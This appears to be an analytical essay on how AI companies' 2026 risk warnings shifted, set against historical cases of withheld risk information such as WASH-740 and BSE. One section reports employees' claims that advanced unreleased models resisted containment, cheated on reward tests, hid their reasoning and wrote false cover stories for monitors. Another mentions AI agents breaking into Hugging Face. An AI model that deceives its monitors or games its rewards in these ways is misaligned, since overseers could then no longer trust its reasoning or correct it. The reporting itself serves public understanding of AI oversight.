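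OpenAI's tone changed on September 6, 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when he and a colleague realized they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and wondered how to alert people. He now expected that AI might soon drive its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He asked for "extreme caution" and feared that no one was prepared. He said OpenAI would unilaterally stop scaling up its models if necessary, but thought this wouldn't be enough without international coordination.

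Within about a week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote that the company would support international efforts to decide "when and how development should slow or stop." In April, he had complained that some of the talk about AI was not responsible. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) also quoted Altman's new position that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Altman still expected rapid progress, but slower than it could be.

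In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so companies could use it to compare how fast they are advancing. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

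### Anthropic asks for stricter rules

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, advised readers to "avoid doomerism," by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. His own warnings in the essay were still severe. He described how AI might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and he wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up."

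His policy proposals also became more demanding. Amodei explained in June 2026 that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had mainly asked that developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and a law written too early might miss them. He now wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to see whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate research that made those dangers worse. The government could block the model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

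Amodei went further in September and asked companies to slow down. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying how to align them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were capable of deception and cyberattacks, so he believed researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

His November essay combined this alarm with much reassurance. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," and wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small." This frustrated the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is much greater. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted the claim without arguing for it. He also thought Amodei had to believe it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of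 building the technology to make it safer.

Amodei's "very small" is compatible with the estimate of his colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, because Amodei was describing what happens if people choose well. If both are right, the chance that people choose badly must be at least roughly 10%. A reader who remembers the "very small" but forgets the condition would greatly underestimate the risk.

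### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Hassabis said of Amodei's call for a slowdown that "the direction is correct," but that the details needed work. Earlier in 2026 he had proposed a standards body that would test models for dangers to national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which operates under government supervision.

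Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, wrote "Dario is right" and reminded people that he had long been sounding the alarm. He suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model before its release. He has acted less cautiously than he talks. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on training more powerful models, and within months he was building a competitor to OpenAI.

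Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He wrote that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can slow down by itself if it needs to. Huamani noted that Zuckerberg has long been more optimistic than other AI executives, so his statement wasn't a retreat from an earlier warning.

### Why the two kinds of warning diverged

| | April–June 2026 | September–November 2026 |
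|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on jobs | Altman withdraws his forecast | Altman remains optimistic |
| OpenAI on catastrophe | Altman asks for calmer rhetoric | Pachocki asks for "extreme caution"; Altman supports slower development |
| Anthropic on jobs | Amodei sounds hopeful in May and worried again in June | The company publishes scenarios of severe disruption |
| Anthropic on catastrophe | Amodei asks for binding tests | Amodei asks the industry to slow down |

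New evidence explains much of this. By the spring, executives could cite several reassuring reports about employment. Meanwhile, the evidence of dangerous abilities became harder to dismiss. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found previously unknown flaws in decades-old software. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and over the summer AI began to speed up its own development. An executive responding only to the evidence would have worried less about near-term job losses and more about losing control of AI.

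This explanation works less well for 2025. Models improved enormously between Altman's two Senate appearances, yet he sounded less alarmed at the second. Political incentives explain that change better, but they don't explain well why some developers asked for a slowdown in September 2026. Those developers were contradicting President Trump, whose goodwill they needed. Trump was still dismissing the danger, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

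Public hostility may also have affected warnings about job losses and warnings about catastrophe differently, because far more Americans fear job losses than extinction. A forecast of layoffs also embarrasses the businesses that buy AI, since they would be dismissing people. A general warning about catastrophe harms any one developer less. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic kept warning about both.

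The September uproar did not start these warnings. Amodei had proposed binding tests three months earlier, and Pachocki's essay appeared two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pachocki may have been hurrying to correct misunderstandings after details of a new model's design leaked, which is how Mowshowitz (2026) read it in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan only after the resignation, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, described their agreement as coming in its wake. The uproar could have made it easier for them to join in.

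### The charge that fear is a sales pitch

Many critics complain instead that developers exaggerate the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He compared AI companies to the cigarette executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. In his view, AI companies have found a better method, which is to talk about the end of civilization. He argued that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

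His main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission's list of AI risks covered problems that people had already documented. By September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating language from the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to water down much of the Act. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it.

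The example shows that the extinction statement reached people in power, but it is weaker evidence that the statement protected companies. The Act became law in 2024 with its rules on discrimination, and legislators had added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models while extinction was in the news. The moratorium letter doesn't implicate the whole industry, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis didn't sign it. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

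David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made a more specific accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark published an essay on why some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt startups. Regulatory capture means getting a regulator to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei answered a week later that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's transparency law, SB 53, for companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

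In an April 2026 memo, Denise Dresser, revenue chief of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, said that Anthropic's story was "built on fear." She also accused Anthropic of failing to secure enough computing power and of overstating its annualized revenue by $8 billion. Platformer noted that accounting rules allow both companies' methods of counting revenue. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that OpenAI's leaders "should stop caricaturing Anthropic." He thought the memo encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

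The memo doesn't fit well with the idea that fear sells, either. Dresser predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win, so she seems to have seen fear as a weakness in a competitor's pitch. But Anthropic's last reported revenue was $30 billion a year, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, though the companies count revenue differently. Customers may have bought Claude because it was good at writing code, regardless of what they thought about extinction.

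### What each company stood to gain

Sacks's accusation is plausible because safety rules usually cost small companies proportionally more. If testing cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on testing, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20%. But if companies with revenue below $500 million were exempt, the startup would pay nothing, and the smallest company that had to comply would spend 2% of its revenue. Amodei's testing proposal also has a threshold, based on computing power, so it would mostly bind Anthropic and its largest competitors.

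Amodei also argued against some of the things a company would want from a friendly regulator. In the November passages that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed offered much more protection from lawsuits. Until September 2026, the charge of cynicism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because Altman had spoken of extinction for years while his company fought several attempts to regulate it.

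Anthropic still had a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its share sale on November 19 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A warning that changed that valuation by 1% would have gained or cost the company's owners $15 billion. Karpf noted a report that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An investor who heard both the warnings and that figure might conclude that the product was extraordinarily powerful and its maker unusually careful, but she might also worry that a regulator would shut it down.

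Since a warning could have moved the price either way, Anthropic's actions are better evidence. In September, before the sale, it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This was a real risk, because they might find something that would frighten investors. The pause in releasing new advanced models is harder to interpret, because news of it came on November 30, when the company already had the investors' money. Anthropic may have paused as soon as its tests gave it a reason to, or waited until a pause would do it less harm.

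Huamani and Chan reported that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its work on safety. If frightening people reliably helped sell shares, the autumn would have been an excellent time for OpenAI to go public. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and citing safety makes a company look good.

Some of the other proposals would have helped the people who made them. Musk suggested letting competitors inspect each new model before release, which would give a company that was behind an early look at the leader's work. The industry would probably have to pay for Hassabis's standards body, an arrangement he justified by the cost of computing power and expert staff. A regulator that depends on the companies it tests may hesitate to fail them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft objected to any arrangement controlled by "a handful of entities".

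Those who play down the danger also have something to gain. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "we don't need any new laws," and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Meta stands to avoid limits on its own models. Everyone in this dispute has commercial motives, so we can't use them to judge whether a warning is true. A company can sincerely believe its product is dangerous and also notice that saying so attracts attention.

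### What employees said about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios published evidence that the danger might be greater than the companies were admitting. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some people thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

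The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for passing a test. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around its safety limits. Developers also try to catch bad intentions early by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

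Neither company denied the story in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

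Anonymous sources can reveal a serious disagreement that nobody will discuss by name, and with more than two dozen of them, it is unlikely that a single disgruntled employee made it up. But they can't show how common the view is. If the companies employ 10,000 people between them and only 2% think the models are too dangerous to release, that is still 200 people, more than enough to supply every source in the article. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than their colleagues do. Some of the sources may have been repeating what the same colleague told them, and readers have no test results to check.

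Much of what they said was also already public. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki wrote in a September essay that reading a model's reasoning was becoming less effective as a safeguard. Hubinger had endorsed a warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Amodei repeated the sentiment when Anthropic's shares began trading. The article added details that the executives had left out, such as the cover stories and the argument over whether to train new models at all. Leaving out such details can mislead people, but it does not amount to understatement.

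Several employees told Mills that executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were. If so, the executives may have believed their own milder statements. The same employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, but a prediction about what executives would do doesn't show what they believed.

### A statement against Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) six days before the Axios article and one day before the company's share sale. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported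 that the organizers pointed to Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The Center for AI Safety led the effort three and a half years after Amodei signed its statement on extinction. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the signers a "rare coalition." Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write the center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

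The signers had different views about AI, even though they agreed about Anthropic. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Soares could sign because he thought Anthropic was reckless, and Verdon because he objected to a company gathering power in the name of safety. Some signers also had ties to other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who cofounded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who cofounded Hugging Face. The number of signatures is therefore little evidence of how dangerous the signers thought AI was.

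The statement accepts Anthropic's warnings about AI as sincere and asks why the company keeps building it. It accuses Anthropic of making itself look safer than it is, not of hiding its beliefs about AI in general. The dropped commitment supports this accusation better than the signatures do, because anyone can compare the old pledge with the new one. In his November essay, Amodei conceded part of the criticism. He argued that a leading company has the most influence over how carefully its competitors behave, but admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

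## When has fear of public reaction kept known risks quiet?

Outsiders can often tell that an AI developer has left something out of a public statement, but they rarely learn why. Older cases are easier to judge because historians and official inquiries have read the minutes, drafts and letters in which people gave their reasons. American nuclear officials in the 1960s and British officials dealing with mad cow disease both withheld information because they expected the public to overreact. Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, later feared a public backlash, but it did not happen.

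### A reactor study with worse results than the last one

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities didn't want to build reactors without insurance against a catastrophe, and private insurers would cover only $60 million. Before Congress agreed to add $500 million of public money, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do.

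Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. In the worst case they considered, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Congress passed the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, with little debate.

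In 1964, with the law due to expire in three years, Representative Chet Holifield asked the AEC, almost in passing, to update the report. Walker (1992), a historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's safety work in the 1970s, used the AEC's records to reconstruct what happened next in *Containing the Atom*. Some officials expected milder results because engineers had learned a great deal about reactors in the seven years since the first study. But reactors had also grown. The first study assumed a plant that produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, while the second assumed one that produced 1,000 megawatts and therefore held far more radioactive material.

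For the worst case, the scientists assumed that the fuel melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building around the reactor. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimates from both versions.

| Worst case | 1957 report | 1964–65 revision |
|---|---|---|
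| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

These numbers were rough. At one meeting, the Brookhaven experts said the consequences would be 40 to 100 times worse than estimated in 1957, but the revised death toll is only about 13 times the 1957 figure, and the property damage about 2.4 times.

The AEC hoped to put the figures in perspective by showing how unlikely such an accident was. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which had data on about 1,500 reactor-years of operation (for example, 100 reactors running for 15 years each). The firm was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is

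(1 − *p*)^1500

which falls to 5% when *p* is about one in 500. The firm thought the real risk was lower but didn't have enough data to prove it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, pointed out that at one in 500, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

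### How the AEC decided to say less

AEC officials worried about public opinion from the start. When the steering committee first met, in August 1964, its members agreed to avoid both excessive pessimism, which might make it hard to gain "public acceptance of nuclear energy," and anything that looked like a whitewash. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that developed reactors, later warned his colleagues that opponents of new plants would ignore any statement about how unlikely the worst case was. He was especially worried about the coal industry, which was campaigning against federal support for nuclear power.

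The AEC also needed the accident to look serious. If it told Congress that the containment building would hold, the estimated damage would be so small that nobody would need public insurance. But publishing the worst case might turn people against the reactors the AEC wanted to insure.

Over the next ten months, officials removed more and more from what they planned to publish. The Brookhaven scientists dropped the casualty figures early because they thought the numbers were too uncertain and were sure to cause an emotional reaction. In December, Clifford Beck, who led the steering committee, proposed a short summary without numbers, with a technical report to follow months later. In January he showed drafts to a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, whose members preferred a few bland phrases. Delegates at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society wanted the AEC to abandon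 the study.

The AEC's five commissioners made the final decision, and one of them, John Palfrey, argued for publishing the study. The AEC was considering whether to allow reactors in cities while also asking Congress to keep insuring them. Palfrey said this amounted to claiming that millions of city residents could live with the risk, even though it was "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume." He thought holding back the study would make the AEC look even worse.

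He lost the argument. On June 18, 1965, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg wrote that a major accident was even less likely than experts had thought in 1957, but that its consequences could be "substantially more" severe. He gave no figures and didn't reveal how much work had gone into the study.

Seaborg's letter left out a great deal, but Walker considers it an accurate summary. Other officials misled people more directly. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to print anything about the study. In August, David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy of the study. Palfrey, who had wanted to publish the study, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

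That spring, the AEC and the coal industry also agreed informally to stop warning the public about real hazards of each other's products. AEC representatives would stop criticizing coal plants for air pollution, and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear power over safety.

### Did the secrecy work?

The AEC's opponents learned about the study almost immediately. Palfrey himself had mentioned it in a speech in December 1964, and in October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. But Pesonen didn't have the figures, and the AEC denied the accusation. Congress had already voted overwhelmingly to extend the insurance for ten years.

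The public did not see the figures until 1973. According to Wellock, the AEC had refused several requests for the study, including one from Senator Mike Gravel, but gave in when Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. By then the AEC had started a new study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the agency's general manager hoped would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey, who had helped hide the earlier figures, had resisted letting Rasmussen estimate the consequences of an accident as well as its probability. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. His resistance fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which fear of having to explain bad results is a reason not to look for them.

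Rasmussen's study proved valuable in a way the AEC hadn't expected. The draft, published in August 1974, put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000, far higher than the one in a million experts had usually assumed. It traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error rather than the dramatic failures engineers had concentrated on. Congress abolished the AEC that year. The suppressed study probably played only a small part, since the agency had also lost a major environmental lawsuit and been accused of silencing a safety expert on its own staff.

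Walker called the secrecy understandable but "inept as well as ill-advised." It gave the AEC's critics an emotional issue and made the agency look dishonest when the study came out. He doesn't think it deprived engineers of important knowledge about safety. For the AEC, though, the secrecy may have been worth it. The agency got its law renewed, and utilities ordered many large reactors in the eight years before anyone outside saw the numbers.

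It is also hard to say whether the AEC was right to be afraid. In the 1970s, Time magazine judged that the 1957 figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. But Walker found that people fighting individual plants in the early 1960s rarely mentioned the figures. When the AEC decided to hide the new figures, it had little evidence that the old ones had done much harm.

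### What the AEC has in common with an AI developer

Like the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an AI developer both promotes a technology and assesses its dangers. The AEC itself released an estimate of 3,400 deaths in 1957, when it needed Congress to insure reactors, but withheld a later estimate of 45,000 after opponents had begun to organize. An AI company that warned the public frankly in 2023 might likewise be less frank about worse results in 2026.

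The clearest parallel is Seaborg's letter, in which he admitted in general terms that an accident could be worse than anyone had thought but left out the numbers. Similarly, AI executives have said publicly that advanced models are becoming harder to control, while details of how unreleased models behaved in tests have reached the public through anonymous employees. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic left out those details because they feared public reaction. An investigator could look for the kind of evidence Walker found, such as an early draft of a system card containing a figure that someone later removed, and a message explaining the removal.

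Secrets are probably harder to keep at an AI company than they were at the AEC. Jacob Coxon reached millions of people within hours of resigning from Anthropic, whereas Pesonen had to write to an official and wait for a reply. The AEC also had no competitor that might publish the same finding first.

### Mad cow disease and the fear of overreaction

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. Scientists confirmed the first British cases in late 1986. Farmers had unknowingly spread the disease through feed that contained the remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

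The government took the possibility seriously enough to ban the feed in 1988 and, in 1989, the sale of cattle brains, spinal cords and certain other organs as human food. A working party of scientists had advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious." Officials often repeated the reassurance without the warning.

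According to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the British government regularly said beef was safe and that it had "no evidence" of people catching BSE. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

There was indeed no evidence that beef had infected people, but diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to cause symptoms. Even if beef had begun infecting people in 1986, hardly anyone would have fallen ill by 1990, so the absence of patients showed very little. An AI company that says it has seen no evidence of harm from a model released last month could mislead people in the same way.

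On March 20, 1996, the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE.

### What the inquiry found

The public BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, spent more than two years examining what officials had known and said. Its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reported that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and were therefore "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction." It did not accuse the government of lying, but it described the government's approach as one "whose object was sedation," in a passage that newspapers quoted widely.

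At the AEC, five commissioners had the final say over what to leave out, whereas with BSE, many people over ten years chose to make statements slightly more comforting than they should have been. The inquiry criticized Sir Kenneth Calman, the government's chief medical officer, for one of these statements. The Telegraph reported that he had reservations about issuing a statement the agriculture ministry wanted, and that the inquiry thought he should have made sure it "fairly reflected his appraisal of the risk." When newspapers covered a girl who had fallen ill at 15, he said there was "not the slightest evidence" that eating beef or hamburgers caused the disease, which the inquiry considered too emphatic.

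If Calman privately thought the risk was greater than his statement implied, he understated it. Most of his colleagues seem to have believed what they said, but they made the mistake of hiding how uncertain they were. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), a speaker said the government "did not trust the public to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty."

Expert advisers also softened their assessments. The Independent reported that the inquiry found this had happened repeatedly and recommended that an advisory committee never "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public. When advisers do this, even a minister who wants to be candid has only the softened assessment to pass on.

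The reassurance also made the safety measures less effective. The government didn't tell the people carrying out and enforcing its precautions that human lives might depend on them. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks he is removing a spinal cord just to satisfy a bureaucratic rule has less reason to remove all of it. In 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been approved for people to eat.

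### What happened to trust and to beef

The inquiry concluded that people felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement and lost confidence in what the government told them about risks. This was the judgment of three people who had heard a great deal of testimony, not a survey result. But the reaction is understandable, since people had heard for years that beef was safe.

Beef sales in Britain fell by about 40% almost at once, and within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. The Telegraph put the cost to taxpayers at more than £5 billion. Sales would have fallen sharply whenever the government announced that beef had probably infected ten young people, so the reassurance can't be blamed for all of this. Shoppers gradually returned. If the government had been open about its uncertainty in 1989, the industry would probably have lost some sales then, and people might have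 been less shocked in 1996.

The new disease eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain, though some scientists had feared tens of thousands of deaths. The inquiry's criticism would hold even if nobody had died, because officials told the public they were more certain than they were.

Britain then set up an independent Food Standards Agency, which Just Food described as a response to the crisis. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farming and food safety, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The inquiry found that the ministry had not made a policy of favoring farmers over consumers, but after such a crisis people had reason to want food safety advice from a separate body.

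The British officials thought the danger was remote and said so, while Dario Amodei and others at AI companies have told the public that AI could be catastrophic. The officials more closely resemble people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who play down the danger. They may well believe what they say, as most of the officials did, but they could still be wrong.

A company could warn the public while its executives reassure staff to prevent leaks. The engineers who maintain a model's safeguards might then not realize how much depends on them, just as the slaughterhouse workers didn't.

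### Nanotechnology and the fear of fear

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, noticed in the 2000s that nanotechnologists were worried about a backlash that hadn't happened. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he examined "folk theories," beliefs that people in a field draw from experience and use to decide what to do. These beliefs may be true, but nobody has checked them systematically.

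Many nanotechnologists believed that the public welcomes a new technology and later turns against it, as they thought had happened with genetically modified crops. In a paper that the physicist Richard Jones summarized in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Rip argued that this "wow-to-yuck" pattern got the history of those crops wrong and made the public seem fickle. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a comment on a research center's blog, also questioned whether the crops were the best guide to nanotechnology's future. Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005) had already described how people tried to predict that future by telling stories about the past, which makes the prediction depend on the story they choose.

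Rip's best example was how nanotechnology insiders reacted to *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about swarms of tiny machines that escape from a laboratory and attack people. Many insiders feared that a film of the book would cause a major backlash. Rip called this nanophobia-phobia, an exaggerated fear that the public would be afraid of nanotechnology.

Evidence suggests that most people had hardly thought about nanotechnology. Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), noted that few people told pollsters they knew much about it. Those who did were substantially more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, called the public "enthusiastic but cautious."

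This didn't prove that learning about nanotechnology makes people like it more, because those who already knew about it might have been people who like new technology in general. Kahan and his colleagues therefore gave Americans balanced information about its risks and benefits. People divided along cultural lines, with some becoming more favorable and others more worried, depending on how they felt about technological risks in general. Nanotechnologists were right that public support wasn't guaranteed, but wrong to expect everyone to react the same way. Foresight Institute's *NanoPhobia … Phobia* quoted a similar complaint by Jones, that scientists too often treat the public as "an undifferentiated mass."

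Nanotechnology is the weakest of these cases as evidence that fear kept known risks quiet. Rip documented a fear, but neither he nor the others describe a known hazard that researchers agreed to hide, and scientists were openly studying whether tiny particles could damage the lungs. Jones mentioned that Rip had noticed European advocates of nanotechnology making more modest claims about its benefits than Americans did, so fear of disappointing people can evidently reduce hype as well as candor.

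Fear of a backlash may even have led to more discussion of nanotechnology's risks. Mody wrote that research on the field's ethical, legal and social issues barely existed before 2003, but had a journal and a professional society by 2008. He didn't attribute this growth to fear of a backlash. But people in the field who wanted to avoid what they thought had happened to genetically modified crops had good reason to start talking to the public early.

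AI developers have much better grounds for their fears, as the polls and the attack on Sam Altman's house show. They could still be wrong about what makes people angry. Opposition to data centers grew without much change in beliefs about AI, so an executive who thinks frank warnings caused the anger may be relying on a folk theory of his own. He could test it by having pollsters show one group a frank warning and another a reassuring message, then compare how the groups feel about his company.

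### Why tobacco and oil companies are a poor comparison

Critics often compare AI developers with oil companies or, as Kayser-Bril did, with cigarette makers. The oil and cigarette companies hid risks more blatantly than the AEC did. In 1963 the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe it was. Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming by the early 1980s, but the company later spent years publicly emphasizing uncertainty in the science.

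Cigarette companies understated the danger, but this is little evidence about the effects of backlash. They would have had the same reasons to hide it from a friendly public, since smokers who believed the warnings might quit and those who were already ill might sue. Unlike the AEC and the British government, which worried that people would react more strongly than the facts justified, tobacco executives had more reason to worry about a justified reaction.

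The two motives can overlap, since the AEC also wanted to protect an industry's growth. AI companies have both kinds of reason for silence. Unlike the cigarette makers, several have said publicly that their product could be catastrophic, but they could still hide a particular flaw. If a company did, its internal messages could help show why. Worries about damages and canceled contracts would suggest a motive like the tobacco companies', while worries about protests and polls would suggest one closer to the AEC's.

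## Did openness or reassurance serve gene technology better?

The Atomic Energy Commission hid its worst figures, but in 1974 a group of American biologists announced that their own experiments might be dangerous and asked scientists everywhere to stop some of them. More than twenty years later, companies selling genetically modified crops in Europe mostly told people that the food was safe. The biologists ended up with light rules and a booming field, while the companies met so much opposition that Europe stopped approving new crops for years. The two cases differed in much besides candor, so the contrast is weaker evidence for openness than it first appears.

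### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the hybrid would reproduce in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

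Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique simple enough for many laboratories to use. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes researchers phoning Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment." When he asked about the risks, he found they hadn't thought about them.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiments. One kind gave bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. The signers said they didn't know whether the danger was real. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium,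 although many had protested against it.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for this research, reconstructed the meeting from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Sixteen journalists were invited on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. On the last morning, the scientists voted to resume most experiments under safeguards, with only four or five against. One of those opposed was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed Berg's letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

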